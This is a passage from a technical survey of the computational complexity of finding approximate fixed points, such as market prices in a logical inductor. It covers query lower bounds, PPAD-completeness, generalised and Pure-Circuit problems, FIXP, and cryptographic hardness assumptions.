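| 10^(−9) | 4.6 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 10^(−10) | 4.6 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^20 |

The bounds grow at the same rate but differ by a factor of more than 10^11. The theorem excludes any algorithm whose number of evaluations keeps growing more slowly than a factor of 100 per digit of accuracy, but it is consistent with one that needs only 42 evaluations at an accuracy of one millionth.

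The lower bound also becomes trivial if the accuracy stays fixed while the number of sentences, d, grows. Once 8192·d² exceeds M/ε, the expression in brackets rounds down to 0. Proving hardness for a market that adds sentences every day requires a bound that stays exponential as d grows.

### Randomised algorithms

Alice can delay her choice of path because she can predict how Bob will respond to each answer. If Bob flips coins, she has to fix the path before she knows how they land, so this strategy fails. Proofs for randomised algorithms usually choose the path at random instead. If every deterministic algorithm fails on a large share of the random paths, then every randomised algorithm fails with substantial probability on at least one path.

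Randomisation does help with local search, a similar problem where the task is to find a grid point whose value is no higher than its neighbours' values. Simina Brânzei and Jiawei Li discuss it in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*. On a d-dimensional grid with n points along each side, deterministic algorithms need about n^(d−1) evaluations. A randomised algorithm that David Aldous published in 1983 evaluates t random points and then walks downhill from the one with the lowest value. Only about n^d/t grid points are likely to have lower values, so the walk takes at most about that many steps. Setting t = n^(d/2) balances the two parts, and the algorithm then needs about n^(d/2) evaluations in total. With d = 4 and n = 1,000, this is about a million evaluations instead of a billion.

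The same trick does not work for fixed points. In local search, a point's value indicates how much of the descent remains, so the algorithm can pick the random point that is furthest along. An arrow on a hidden path shows which way the path goes but not how far away its end is. According to Chen and Deng, Xi Chen and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2007 that randomised algorithms also need about n^(d−1) evaluations to find a fixed point on the grid, so for fixed d, randomness saves at most a constant factor.

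Quantum algorithms might need fewer evaluations because they can evaluate a function at many points in superposition. Chen and Deng cite a lower bound of n^((d−1)/2) for them, and the best algorithm takes about n^(d/2). For d = 3, each additional digit of precision still multiplies the lower bound by 10.

### Constant accuracy and many sentences

If the accuracy is constant and the number of dimensions grows, the bounds depend on how one measures the residual. For residuals measured by their largest coordinate, Hirsch and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for deterministic algorithms, and Yakov Babichenko later extended it to randomised ones (Ganor, Karthik C. S. and Pálvölgyi, 2019, *On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation*).

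A residual that is small in every coordinate is a demanding goal when there are thousands of sentences. A market might be content with prices that are stable for most of them. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* shows that this relaxation does not help in the worst case. It measures a vector v by the root mean square of its coordinates,

‖v‖ = √((v₁² + … + v_d²)/d),

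which is never more than the largest coordinate. Rubinstein proves that there is a constant ε > 0 such that any algorithm, randomised or not, needs 2^Ω(d) evaluations to find a point with ‖f(x) − x‖ ≤ ε. The notation 2^Ω(d) means at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0 and all large d. The functions have Lipschitz constant 1/ε in the same norm, so they do not become steeper as d grows.

Suppose an algorithm stops too early and returns a point where this norm is above ε. No coordinate of the residual exceeds 1, so if q is the fraction of coordinates with a residual above ε/2, then ε² < q + ε²/4, which gives q > 3ε²/4. The algorithm has therefore failed on a constant fraction of the sentences, however many there are.

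The original functions do not give this result, because each step of their path moves to a neighbouring subcube and changes only one coordinate. With 10,000 coordinates, an arrow that moves one of them by 0.1 has a root mean square of only 0.001, so every point on the path would count as an approximate fixed point. Rubinstein needs a path whose steps each change a constant fraction of the coordinates, and he gets one from an error-correcting code. Such a code turns each string of k bits into a somewhat longer one, and any two of the resulting strings differ in a constant fraction of their places. It also lets us recover the original string when a few places are wrong.

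The hidden path now runs through strings of k bits, and its route through the cube uses their encodings. The coordinates form four blocks of equal size. Two blocks hold the encodings of the current string u and the next string v, the third acts as a switch, and the fourth contains the default direction. To get from u to v, the path takes four straight segments:

| Segment | Current block | Next block | Switch |
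|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | changes from u to v | 0 |
| 2 | u | v | changes from 0 to 1 |
| 3 | changes from u to v | v | 1 |
| 4 | v | v | changes from 1 to 0 |

Only one block changes on each segment, so the other blocks identify the segment, even for a point slightly off the path. Computing the function's arrow at such a point therefore only requires querying which strings come before and after the decoded ones. An algorithm that finds an approximate fixed point with few evaluations would thus also find the end of the hidden path through the strings with few queries. But finding that end takes 2^Ω(k) queries, even for randomised algorithms, and d is proportional to k, so the number of evaluations must be exponential in d.

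For functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm, a grid search at constant accuracy takes 2^O(d) evaluations, so the theorem's exponential lower bound is tight up to the constant in the exponent. But the theorem does not give values for ε or c, so it does not tell us the minimum number of evaluations for a market with, for example, 100 sentences.

### Evaluations in parallel

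A market with many processors could evaluate the function at many points at once. Brânzei and Li count how many evaluations an algorithm needs if it must make them in k rounds, or batches. For constant k, constant d ≥ 2 and a constant Lipschitz bound above 1 in the largest-coordinate norm, their theorem puts the number at (1/ε)^a up to a constant factor, where

a = (d^(k+1) − d^k)/(d^k − 1) = (d − 1)·(1 + 1/(d^k − 1)).

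The fraction 1/(d^k − 1) shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so the exponent tends to d − 1, the value for algorithms that can wait for every result. With a single round, the exponent is d, as in a grid search. For three sentences, most of the gain comes from the second round:

| Rounds | Exponent | Cost factor per further digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 178 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 119 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 106 |
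| no limit | 2 | 100 |

The algorithm that achieves this bound divides the grid into blocks, evaluates the function on every block's boundary, and uses Chen and Deng's parity test to choose a block that must contain a solution. It repeats this with smaller blocks inside the chosen one, and in the last round it evaluates every point of the block that remains.

For example, if d = 3, k = 2 and the grid has 10,000 points along each side, the algorithm uses 1,000 blocks with 1,000 points along each side. Their boundaries have about 6 billion points in total, and the block it chooses has another billion inside. Searching the whole grid would take a trillion evaluations.

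To prove the lower bound, Brânzei and Li hide the solution at the end of a random staircase of k segments. Each segment starts where the previous one ended and leads to a random point in a smaller region. An algorithm that makes too few evaluations in a round usually discovers only one more segment in that round. If the later segments stay hidden in this way for at least nine tenths of all possible staircases, the algorithm fails with probability at least 7/40. The bound also holds for randomised algorithms, so with a fixed number of rounds, randomisation helps by at most a constant factor.

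### When the function has a short formula

These lower bounds require no unproven assumptions, but they use functions that can hide any path, and most long paths have no short description.

Suppose two traders have unlimited computing power, and each knows their own demand function completely but not the other's. They want prices at which their demands nearly cancel. If f_A and f_B are their price-correcting maps, they need an approximate fixed point of the average (f_A + f_B)/2. Ganor and colleagues prove that for some constant accuracy and constant Lipschitz bounds, the traders must exchange 2^Ω(d) bits in the worst case, even if they use randomness. If either function had a short formula, the trader who knew it could send it to the other, who could then find the prices alone. So in the hard cases neither function has a short formula.

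A short formula for f also reduces the number of evaluations needed. Suppose some formula of s bits computes f, and the algorithm is given s but not the formula. There are then at most 2^s candidates for f. Their average is a continuous map of the cube into itself, so it has a fixed point x*, and the algorithm evaluates f there. If the residual is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, f(x*) differs from the average by more than ε in some coordinate, so more than a fraction ε of the candidates must give a different value at x*, and the algorithm discards them. It never discards the correct formula, so it needs at most about 0.7s/ε evaluations. For a formula of 10,000 bits and ε = 0.01, that is about 700,000, whatever the number of sentences.

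This procedure is useless in practice because it has to average up to 2^10,000 functions and find a fixed point of the result, but that computation doesn't count in the black-box model. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* cites a similar algorithm by Goldberg and Roth, which finds approximate equilibria of many-player games with short descriptions using a polynomial number of payoff queries but exponential time.

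A logical inductor has its traders' formulas, so any obstacle to finding its prices has to come from the computation itself, and only conditional results are available for that. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) prove an unconditional result and a conditional one from the same construction. They study a function that one player tries to lower and another tries to raise, and look for a point where neither can gain much by a small move. The unconditional result is that an algorithm that can only evaluate the function and its gradient may need exponentially many evaluations in the number of variables. If the algorithm has the formula, the problem is PPAD-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in PPAD has one.

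## What does PPAD-completeness say when the function's formula is known?

Theorists have shown that finding approximate fixed points is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, but no one has proved that finding a market's prices takes exponential time when its traders' formulas are known.

### Search problems that always have a solution

A search problem asks for a string y that stands in a specified relation to the input x. The class TFNP contains the search problems in which every input has a solution, y is at most polynomially longer than x, and a computer can check a proposed y in polynomial time. Factoring is an example, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. Finding an approximate fixed point is another, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution and one evaluation of f is enough to check a proposed one.

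Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every search problem with checkable solutions. This is unlikely to work for problems in TFNP. Papadimitriou (1994) points out in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* that an NP-complete problem in TFNP would imply that NP equals coNP. Every logical formula that no assignment satisfies would then have a short proof of that fact.

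TFNP also seems to have no complete problems, because no procedure can determine from a checker's description whether every input has a solution. Papadimitriou therefore grouped problems by the mathematical argument that guarantees a solution. For PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph", that argument is that a path with one end must have another.

### End-of-the-Line

The defining problem of PPAD, End-of-the-Line, concerns a graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits. The input consists of two circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", each of which turns an n-bit string into another. The graph has an edge from u to a different string v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u. A vertex without a successor has S(u) = u, and one without a predecessor has P(u) = u. The all-zero string 0^n has a successor but no predecessor, so P(0^n) = 0^n ≠ S(0^n). The task is to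 find a string x such that

P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0^n.

The first condition holds at the last vertex of any path, and the second holds at the first vertex of any path that does not start at 0^n. A string where the two circuits are inconsistent also counts as a solution, so the problem does not require a proof that they are consistent.

Here is an example with n = 3:

| Vertex x | P(x) | S(x) |
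|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 101 |
| 001 | 001 | 111 |
| 010 | 011 | 100 |
| 011 | 100 | 010 |
| 100 | 010 | 011 |
| 101 | 000 | 110 |
| 110 | 101 | 110 |
| 111 | 001 | 111 |

The path from 000 goes through 101 and ends at 110. A second path goes from 001 to 111, and the other three vertices form a cycle. The solutions are 110, 001 and 111.

A second end must exist because no vertex has more than one predecessor. Suppose we start at 000 and keep moving to the successor. We can never return to 000, because it has no predecessor, or to any other vertex we have visited, because it would then have two. Since the graph is finite, the path must stop.

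But it may take exponentially many steps to stop. Let n = 100, and let S add 1 to the string, read as a binary number, until it reaches the largest 100-bit number. The circuit needs only a few hundred gates, but the path passes through all 2^100 vertices. At a billion steps a second, following it would take about 40 trillion years. In this case the end is obviously the string of 100 ones. Other circuits produce paths with no visible pattern, and no one knows a general method that finds an end in polynomial time.

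A search problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-the-Line, meaning that one polynomial-time procedure translates each input into circuits S and P, and another translates any solution for those circuits back into a solution of the original problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.

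Finding the end of any path is easier than finding the end of a specified one. Papadimitriou proved that finding the end of the path that starts at 0^n is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. His proof uses Charles Bennett's method for making such a computation reversible, so that each state of the machine has at most one state before it and one after it. The states then form paths, and the path from the starting state ends at the result of the computation. Any stable prices will do for a market, so pricing requires only the easier task.

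### From Brouwer to End-of-the-Line

To show that approximate Brouwer is in PPAD, Papadimitriou uses the walk through coloured triangles. Each triangle with a door becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two triangles that share a door. The edges take their direction from the rule in the earlier example that the walk always goes through doors with the N corner on its left. In a triangle with two doors, this rule makes one the entrance and the other the exit, so S and P can compute the next and previous triangles from the colours of a few grid points.

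The ends of the paths are then the three-coloured triangles and the triangles at outside doors. The bottom edge of the square can have several outside doors, but End-of-the-Line allows only one end that is not a solution. We therefore add a point below the square, colour it N, and join it to every grid point on the bottom edge. The enlarged region has only one outside door, between the new point and the bottom right corner of the square. We label the triangle at that door 0^n. None of the new triangles has a D corner, so the other ends are exactly the three-coloured triangles.

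The method extends to higher dimensions under two conditions. A computer must be able to calculate f at a grid point in polynomial time, because S and P do this at every step. The displacement f(x) − x must also have a Lipschitz constant M that is at most exponential in the length of the input. The grid spacing is roughly ε/M, so each coordinate of a grid point takes about log₂(M/ε) bits. With 100 sentences, M = 1 and ε = 2^(−100), a grid point takes about 10,000 bits, although the grid has about 2^10,000 points.

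If M were 2^(2^100), a single coordinate would take about 2^100 bits to write down. A short formula can produce a function this steep, since starting from 2 and squaring 100 times gives 2^(2^100).

A circuit's description also does not show whether its function satisfies a claimed Lipschitz bound. Papadimitriou avoids this problem by using the circuit to specify f only on a grid with k cells along each side. The circuit may move each grid point by at most 1/k², and f varies linearly between grid points, so f cannot be too steep.

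### From End-of-the-Line to Brouwer

The reduction in the other direction turns the graph into a function whose fixed points lie at the ends of the graph's paths. It resembles the hidden-path construction behind the lower bounds on the number of evaluations, but here S and P determine the route, and the cube may contain many paths and cycles.

Papadimitriou carries this out in three dimensions by dividing the cube into k³ small cubes, where k = 2^(3n), and giving each grid point one of four colours, numbered 0 to 3. Each colour later becomes a direction of displacement, and a small cube with all four colours contains a fixed point. Most of the large cube has colour 0. Each path of the graph becomes a thin line where colours 1, 2 and 3 meet, surrounded by a tube with a radius of about ten grid steps. The tube has one sector for each of these three colours, and the sectors keep colour 0 away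 from the line, so all four colours can meet only where a tube stops.

To lay out the tubes, he gives each vertex a short stretch of a line near one edge of the cube, and each pair of vertices (i, j) a place on another line, near a perpendicular edge that does not meet the first. If the graph has an edge from i to j, a tube runs from vertex i's stretch to the place for (i, j) and then to vertex j's stretch. Because the two lines are skew, the connecting tubes never come close to each other.

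A path may have exponentially many bends, but a small circuit can compute the colour of any grid point. The circuit uses the point's coordinates to work out which few tubes could pass nearby, then calls S and P to check whether those tubes exist. The circuit for f therefore contains S and P and is not much larger than they are. An algorithm that quickly found fixed points from such circuits would also quickly find ends of paths.

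This proof applies only when ε is extremely small. The displacements are at most 1/k², or 2^(−6n), which is below 10^(−18) even for a graph with 1,024 vertices. If ε is larger than 2^(−6n), every point in the cube is an approximate fixed point.

### Generalised circuits

Researchers who want to prove that some other problem is PPAD-hard often start from generalised circuits, which Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng introduced. An ordinary circuit computes its gates in order, from inputs to outputs. A generalised circuit may contain cycles, so a gate's output can affect its own input. The task is to give every node a value between 0 and 1 that is consistent with its gate. Each node is the output of exactly one of the following gates, where u and v are the values of the inputs:

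| Gate | Output, to within ε |
|---|---|
| Constant c | c |
| Multiply by c | c·u |
| Copy | u |
| Add | u + v, or 1 if the sum is larger |
| Subtract | u − v, or 0 if the difference is negative |
| Compare | 1 if u < v − ε; 0 if u > v + ε; otherwise anything |
| OR | 1 if u or v is at least 1 − ε; 0 if both are at most ε; otherwise anything |
| AND | 1 if u and v are both at least 1 − ε; 0 if either is at most ε; otherwise anything |
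| NOT | 1 if u is at most ε; 0 if u is at least 1 − ε; otherwise anything |

The constant c lies between 0 and 1.

For example, let one gate set c to 1, another set b to c − a, and a third set a to b/2. The last two gates form a cycle. One pass around the cycle maps a to (1 − a)/2, and the only fixed point is a = 1/3, which gives b = 2/3. If each gate may be off by ε = 0.03, the errors can add up, so a can lie anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.36.

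Some circuits have a solution only because the compare gate may output anything when its inputs are nearly equal. Suppose one gate sets h to 1/2, another sets b to 1 if a < h and to 0 if a > h, and a third copies b to a. This is the circuit version of the sentence χ that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If the compare gate had to output 0 or 1 even when a = h, no values would satisfy all three gates. Since it can output anything there, a = b = h = 1/2 is a solution.

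A solution always exists, by Brouwer's theorem. Let x be the list of all node values, and let F(x) be the list we get by recomputing every gate from x. We can make F continuous and still consistent with the table, for instance by letting the compare gate fall steadily from 1 to 0 as u rises from v − ε to v + ε. F then has a fixed point, which satisfies every gate. Any x with |F(x) − x| ≤ ε satisfies every gate to within ε, so solving a generalised circuit is a case of approximate Brouwer in which each coordinate of F depends on at most two coordinates of x.

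### From exponentially small accuracy to a constant

Hardness at a large ε is a stronger claim than hardness at a small one, because any algorithm that gets the residual below the small ε also gets it below the large one. If the problem were hard only at exponentially small ε, there might be a fast algorithm for every accuracy needed in practice.

Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou implicitly proved that generalised circuits are PPAD-hard at exponentially small ε. The main difficulty was computing the displacement with compare gates, because a circuit has to determine which small cube contains the point x, and near a boundary between cubes these gates may output anything. As *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* explains, the proof averages the displacement over many points in a ball around x, most of which are far enough from a boundary. This works in a fixed number of dimensions.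 But in that setting, if the Lipschitz constant is bounded, grid search takes polynomial time when 1/ε is polynomial in the input size. The hardness therefore cannot extend to such values of ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

Chen, Deng and Teng reached polynomially small ε, such as 1/n, by letting the number of dimensions grow. Folding a long side of a grid back and forth through an extra dimension shortens it. After enough folds, every side is short, so the grid no longer needs to be exponentially fine. A ball in many dimensions contains too many sample points, so they sampled along a diagonal instead, adding small multiples of (1, 1, …, 1) to x. Each sample point may be close to a boundary in a different dimension, so the number of samples has to grow with the number of dimensions. All of them must also stay close to x, so ε still had to shrink as the problem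 grew.

*Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* removed this last dependence by starting from the functions of Hirsch and colleagues, which are hard even at a constant ε. Their domain is a cube with about twice as many dimensions as a vertex name has bits, and each side needs only a few divisions. Each edge of the graph becomes a path with the same four stages as in the version with error-correcting codes, but each step changes only one coordinate. The edge from 000 to 101 takes six steps, with two to write the new string, two to replace the old one, and one for each of the two flips of the switch.

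Since these functions look the same on every side of a corner, the circuit only has to identify the subcube when x is away from corners. There, x is close to at most one boundary, and a constant number of sample points is enough. The logic gates keep errors from building up as one imprecise gate feeds another, because they treat any value within ε of 0 or 1 as exactly 0 or 1 before adding their own error.

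For some constant ε > 0, finding an approximate fixed point and solving a generalised circuit are both PPAD-hard. The proof does not calculate ε, but *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) says that a careful calculation would give an extremely small value. The proof left open whether a fast algorithm could reach an accuracy of 0.001, which *Pure-Circuit* considers enough for most practical purposes.

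### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas and colleagues obtained a much larger constant by asking what remains of a generalised circuit as ε approaches 1. A gate that should output 0 may then output almost anything except 1, so only the exact values 0 and 1 carry information. In their problem, Pure-Circuit, each node has the value 0, 1 or "garbage", and there are only two kinds of gate:

- NOR has two inputs. It outputs 1 if both are 0, and 0 if at least one is 1, even when the other is garbage. In all other cases it may output anything.
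- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If the input is garbage, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

Garbage values ensure that a solution exists. A cycle of three NOT gates has no consistent assignment if every node must be 0 or 1, but it has one if all three nodes can be garbage. Without PURIFY gates, making every node garbage would solve any circuit.

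The proof that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-hard starts from a PPAD-hard grid problem related to Sperner's lemma and does not construct a continuous function. In the grid problem, a circuit gives each grid point a sign for each coordinate. The sign is plus where that coordinate has its smallest value and minus where it has its largest, so the signs behave like the directions in which a map from the cube to itself moves points. A solution is a set of grid points, at most one step apart in each coordinate, that together have both signs in every coordinate.

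Take a two-dimensional grid with ten points along each side. The Pure-Circuit instance stores a grid point in 20 nodes, ten for each coordinate, and the number of ones gives the coordinate's value. It then processes these nodes in a loop:

1. Trees of PURIFY gates make 600 copies of the stored point. Each tree can have garbage at only one of its 600 ends, so at most 20 copies contain any garbage.
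2. Each copy goes through the sign circuit, with 1 for plus and 0 for minus. The copies without garbage get the correct signs.
3. For each coordinate, AND and OR gates built from the two basic kinds sort the 600 signs. Any garbage ends up within a stretch of 20 places.
4. The instance takes the signs at places 40, 80 and so on up to 400, and feeds these ten values back into the nodes that store the coordinate.

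At most one of the ten values can come from the garbage stretch. The copies without garbage therefore represent points that differ by at most one step in each coordinate. Suppose they all had a plus in the first coordinate. Then everything after the first 20 places of the sorted list would be 1, and the loop would store ten ones. The first coordinate would then have its largest value, where the sign must be minus, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that they can't all have a minus. So the copies have both signs in every coordinate, which solves the grid problem.

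The argument contains no ε, so accuracy is lost only in the translation to generalised circuits, where values up to ε stand for 0 and values from 1 − ε stand for 1. To imitate PURIFY, one gate checks whether u > 0.3 and another checks whether u > 0.7. The constant 0.3 can be off by ε, and the compare gate needs a further margin of ε. The first check therefore outputs 0 when u stands for 0 if ε < 0.3 − 2ε, and outputs 1 for every u ≥ 0.5 if 0.5 > 0.3 + 2ε. Both conditions hold exactly when ε < 0.1. By symmetry, the second check outputs 0 for every u ≤ 0.5 under the same bound, so at least one of the two outputs is always a clear 0 or 1. NOR allows slightly more error, up to 1/9.

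Generalised circuits are therefore PPAD-hard for every ε < 0.1. At ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, since giving every node the value 1/2 satisfies every gate in the table. For the range in between, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was previously known for any constant below 1/2, and that beyond a certain point a hardness proof has to start from a stronger problem, such as Pure-Circuit, or exploit additional structure.

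Deligkas and colleagues found the exact hardness threshold for approximate equilibria in polymatrix games with two actions per player. In these games, each player plays separate two-player games against several others and uses the same strategy in all of them. Here, an approximate equilibrium is one in which players use only actions whose payoffs are within ε of the best available, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Finding one is PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/3, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3.

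### Satisfying most of the gates

All these results require a small error in every coordinate or at every gate. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* proves that, for functions given by arbitrary circuits, the problem remains PPAD-hard at some constant ε even if only the root mean square of the residual must be small.

The corresponding claim for generalised circuits, called "PCP for PPAD", is still a conjecture. Under this conjecture, satisfying all but a small constant fraction of the gates, each to within a constant error, is already PPAD-hard. The theorem about functions does not prove it, because a circuit may need many gates to compute a single coordinate. If 1% of the gates in a million-gate circuit can fail, those 10,000 failures might be enough to corrupt every coordinate.

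*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) restates the conjecture for Pure-Circuit as the claim that, for some constant δ > 0, satisfying a fraction 1 − δ of the gates is PPAD-hard. Proofs about markets often need this version. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) studies a scheme that allocates goods by giving people artificial budgets to spend on probabilities of receiving them. It notes that the forms of fixed-point hardness already proved are not the ones needed for approximate market equilibria. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (October 2026) still had to assume the conjecture to extend its hardness result to a constant error.

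### Few dimensions and many digits

Finding an approximate fixed point at a constant ε can be hard in many dimensions, but pricing only two sentences can also be hard if the prices need many digits. Papadimitriou left the two-dimensional case open in 1994, because tubes that pass over each other in space would cross in the plane. Deligkas and colleagues note that techniques from Chen and Deng's later work reduce End-of-the-Line to a two-dimensional grid problem with exponentially many points along each side.

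A crossing is harmless because any end counts as a solution. Suppose one path goes from west to east and another from south to north. Where they meet, we can connect the western part to the northern part and the southern part to the eastern part, so that the new paths don't cross. This changes which beginning leads to which end, so it wouldn't work if the task were to find the end of one particular path. It may also create a cycle, but it neither adds nor removes an end.

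The following table shows how the difficulty depends on dimension and accuracy, for functions with a constant Lipschitz bound:

| Number of dimensions | Constant ε | Exponentially small ε |
|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Fixed, two or more | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Growing with the input | PPAD-complete for small enough ε | PPAD-complete |

In two dimensions, Chen and Deng's parity test takes about 10^100 evaluations to reach 100 digits of accuracy. An algorithm that reads the function's formula might avoid those evaluations, but if it ran in polynomial time for every formula, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time.

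### Getting close to an exact fixed point

PPAD captures the search for a small residual. Getting close to an exact fixed point can be much harder, even when a point with a small residual is easy to find. An example is the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether √d₁ + … + √d_n is at most k, given whole numbers d₁, …, d_n and k. The sum can be extremely close to k, and no one knows whether a polynomial number of digits is always enough to decide. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, whether this problem is even in NP has been a major open question since the 1970s.

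We can write it as a fixed-point problem. Choose a whole number D whose square is at least as large as every d_i, and define a map on n + 1 variables by

z_i → z_i + (d_i/D² − z_i²)/2,

y → y + (z₁ + … + z_n − k/D), cut off at 0 and 1.

The map takes the cube into itself, and at a fixed point each z_i equals √d_i/D. If the sum of the square roots exceeds k, the amount added to y there is positive, so y must be 1; if the sum is below k, the amount is negative, so y must be 0. In either case, any point less than 1/2 away from the exact fixed point is enough to determine whether the sum exceeds k.

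A small residual is much easier to achieve. Binary search finds each z_i to any desired precision. If the amount added to y exceeds ε in magnitude, we set y to 1 when the amount is positive and 0 when it is negative. Otherwise, any y works.

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that this difficulty also arises in three-player games. For any ε > 0, they construct games with a single equilibrium, in which a certain strategy is played with probability either 0 or at least 1 − ε. Deciding which is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. They prove a similar result for prices in economies with a single equilibrium. Placing these approximation problems in NP, let alone in PPAD, would therefore settle the old question of whether the square-root sum problem is in NP.

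Etessami and Yannakakis define FIXP as the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from rational constants with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for this class. Approximating a solution takes at most a polynomial amount of memory, and they know of no better general bound.

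The extra difficulty comes from multiplying or dividing variables by one another. A function that uses only addition, maximum and multiplication by constants is piecewise linear and has a rational fixed point with polynomially many digits. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding exact fixed points of such functions is PPAD-complete.

A logical inductor needs only a small residual, so it could set a safe price for a sentence whose price behaves like y without solving the square-root sum problem.

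## How strong is the evidence that PPAD problems are hard?

No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, so the evidence that they are hard is indirect. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if P equals NP, a computer can solve any TFNP problem, including every problem in PPAD, in polynomial time by working out a solution one bit at a time.

### Why NP-hardness is out of reach

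The usual indirect evidence that a problem is hard is a proof of NP-hardness, but no TFNP problem can be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. Goldberg and Hollender (2019), in *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete*, credit this result to Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991).

To see why, suppose that finding satisfying assignments for logical formulas reduces to finding approximate fixed points. Then one fast procedure turns any formula φ into a function f, and another turns any approximate fixed point of f into either an assignment that satisfies φ or the answer "none exists".

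Now suppose no assignment satisfies φ. By Brouwer's theorem, f still has an approximate fixed point x, which would be a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable. A sceptic would evaluate f once to check x, then run the second procedure on it and get "none exists". This answer must be correct, because if φ were satisfiable, the procedure would turn every approximate fixed point into a satisfying assignment. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The argument uses only the facts that a solution always exists and is easy to check, so it covers all of TFNP.

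Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents a theorem by Hubáček, Naor and Yogev that if some NP problem is hard on average, then some TFNP problem is too. Suppose a sampler turns n random bits r into a formula that is satisfiable about half the time, and no fast algorithm can tell which formulas are satisfiable much better than by guessing. Fix 2n random strings, and use each one to flip some of the bits of r, which gives 2n formulas. For any one r, the chance that all 2n are unsatisfiable is about 2^(−2n). There are only 2^n choices of r, so almost certainly the task of satisfying at least one of the 2n formulas has a solution for every r. A fast algorithm for this task would beat guessing, because we could hide the formula we want to test at a random position among the others.

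But a satisfying assignment is not the end of a path, so the theorem does not apply to PPAD. Roughgarden lists a version for PPAD as an open problem.

### Black-box bounds and equivalent problems

The earliest evidence that PPAD problems are hard was the exponential lower bounds in the black-box model. They imply that a fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line must exploit the internal structure of the circuits S and P. This is sometimes easy, as with the circuit that counts up to the largest 100-bit number. For general circuits, Roughgarden knows of no promising approach to even a subexponential algorithm.

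Black-box arguments also separate PPAD from similar classes, such as PPA. PPA contains PPAD and is defined by removing the edge directions from End-of-the-Line. Goldberg and Hollender cite a proof that the two classes differ when algorithms can only query the graph. This suggests that PPAD is easier than PPA, but not that either is hard once the circuits are known.

The variety of PPAD-complete problems is another reason to believe they are hard. One comes from the hairy ball theorem in topology, which implies that there is always a point on Earth with no horizontal wind. Goldberg and Hollender showed that finding an approximate version of such a point is PPAD-complete. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game or of many kinds of market is also PPAD-complete, and economists have looked for fast ways to find these equilibria since the 1960s.

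Each of these problems is a translation of the others, so they don't provide independent evidence. Researchers can also fail for a long time to find a fast algorithm that exists. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, recall that Savani and von Stengel found two-player games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps. But most versions of the simplex method for linear programming also take exponentially many steps in the worst case, and linear programming turned out to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

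### Hard instances from cryptography

Cryptographers have built instances of End-of-the-Line that no one can solve quickly unless a specific cryptographic assumption is false.

Some arguments that PPAD problems are hard start with a long computation that seems to have no shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large N. The computation's states form a path that ends at the result. Papadimitriou's work on specified ends shows that this is not enough to make End-of-the-Line hard, because the end of any path counts as a solution. The graph also contains states that the computation never reaches, and these can lie on other paths whose ends are easy to find.

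The remedy is to attach to each state a short proof that the computation reaches it. S and P map any string without a valid proof to itself, so that string is not a solution. Given the proof for one state, S must be able to compute the proof for the next. It must also be infeasible to find a second valid proof for any state, since a second proof could start another path. Bennett's method for reversible computation supplies the predecessor circuit, P. To solve the instance, an algorithm must then either reach the result of the computation or forge a proof.

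In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen used signatures as the proofs. A secret key gives each number i a signature, and S turns i and its signature into i + 1 and its signature. S contains the key, so they hid the key by obfuscating S, which scrambles the program without changing what it computes.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2019) chose a computation that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. Their proofs come from a protocol in which a verifier asks random questions. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic replaces the verifier with a hash function, so the prover can generate the questions alone. This replacement is safe only if no one can find a false proof that answers the questions the hash function produces.

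Later work based this safety on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations modulo a whole number when each equation is off by a small random amount. Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2020) combined it with repeated squaring, and Jawale and colleagues (2021) needed only learning with errors. Both results assume subexponential hardness, meaning that for some small c > 0, even algorithms running in time 2^(n^c) fail.

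A program can generate hard instances of all four kinds in polynomial time:

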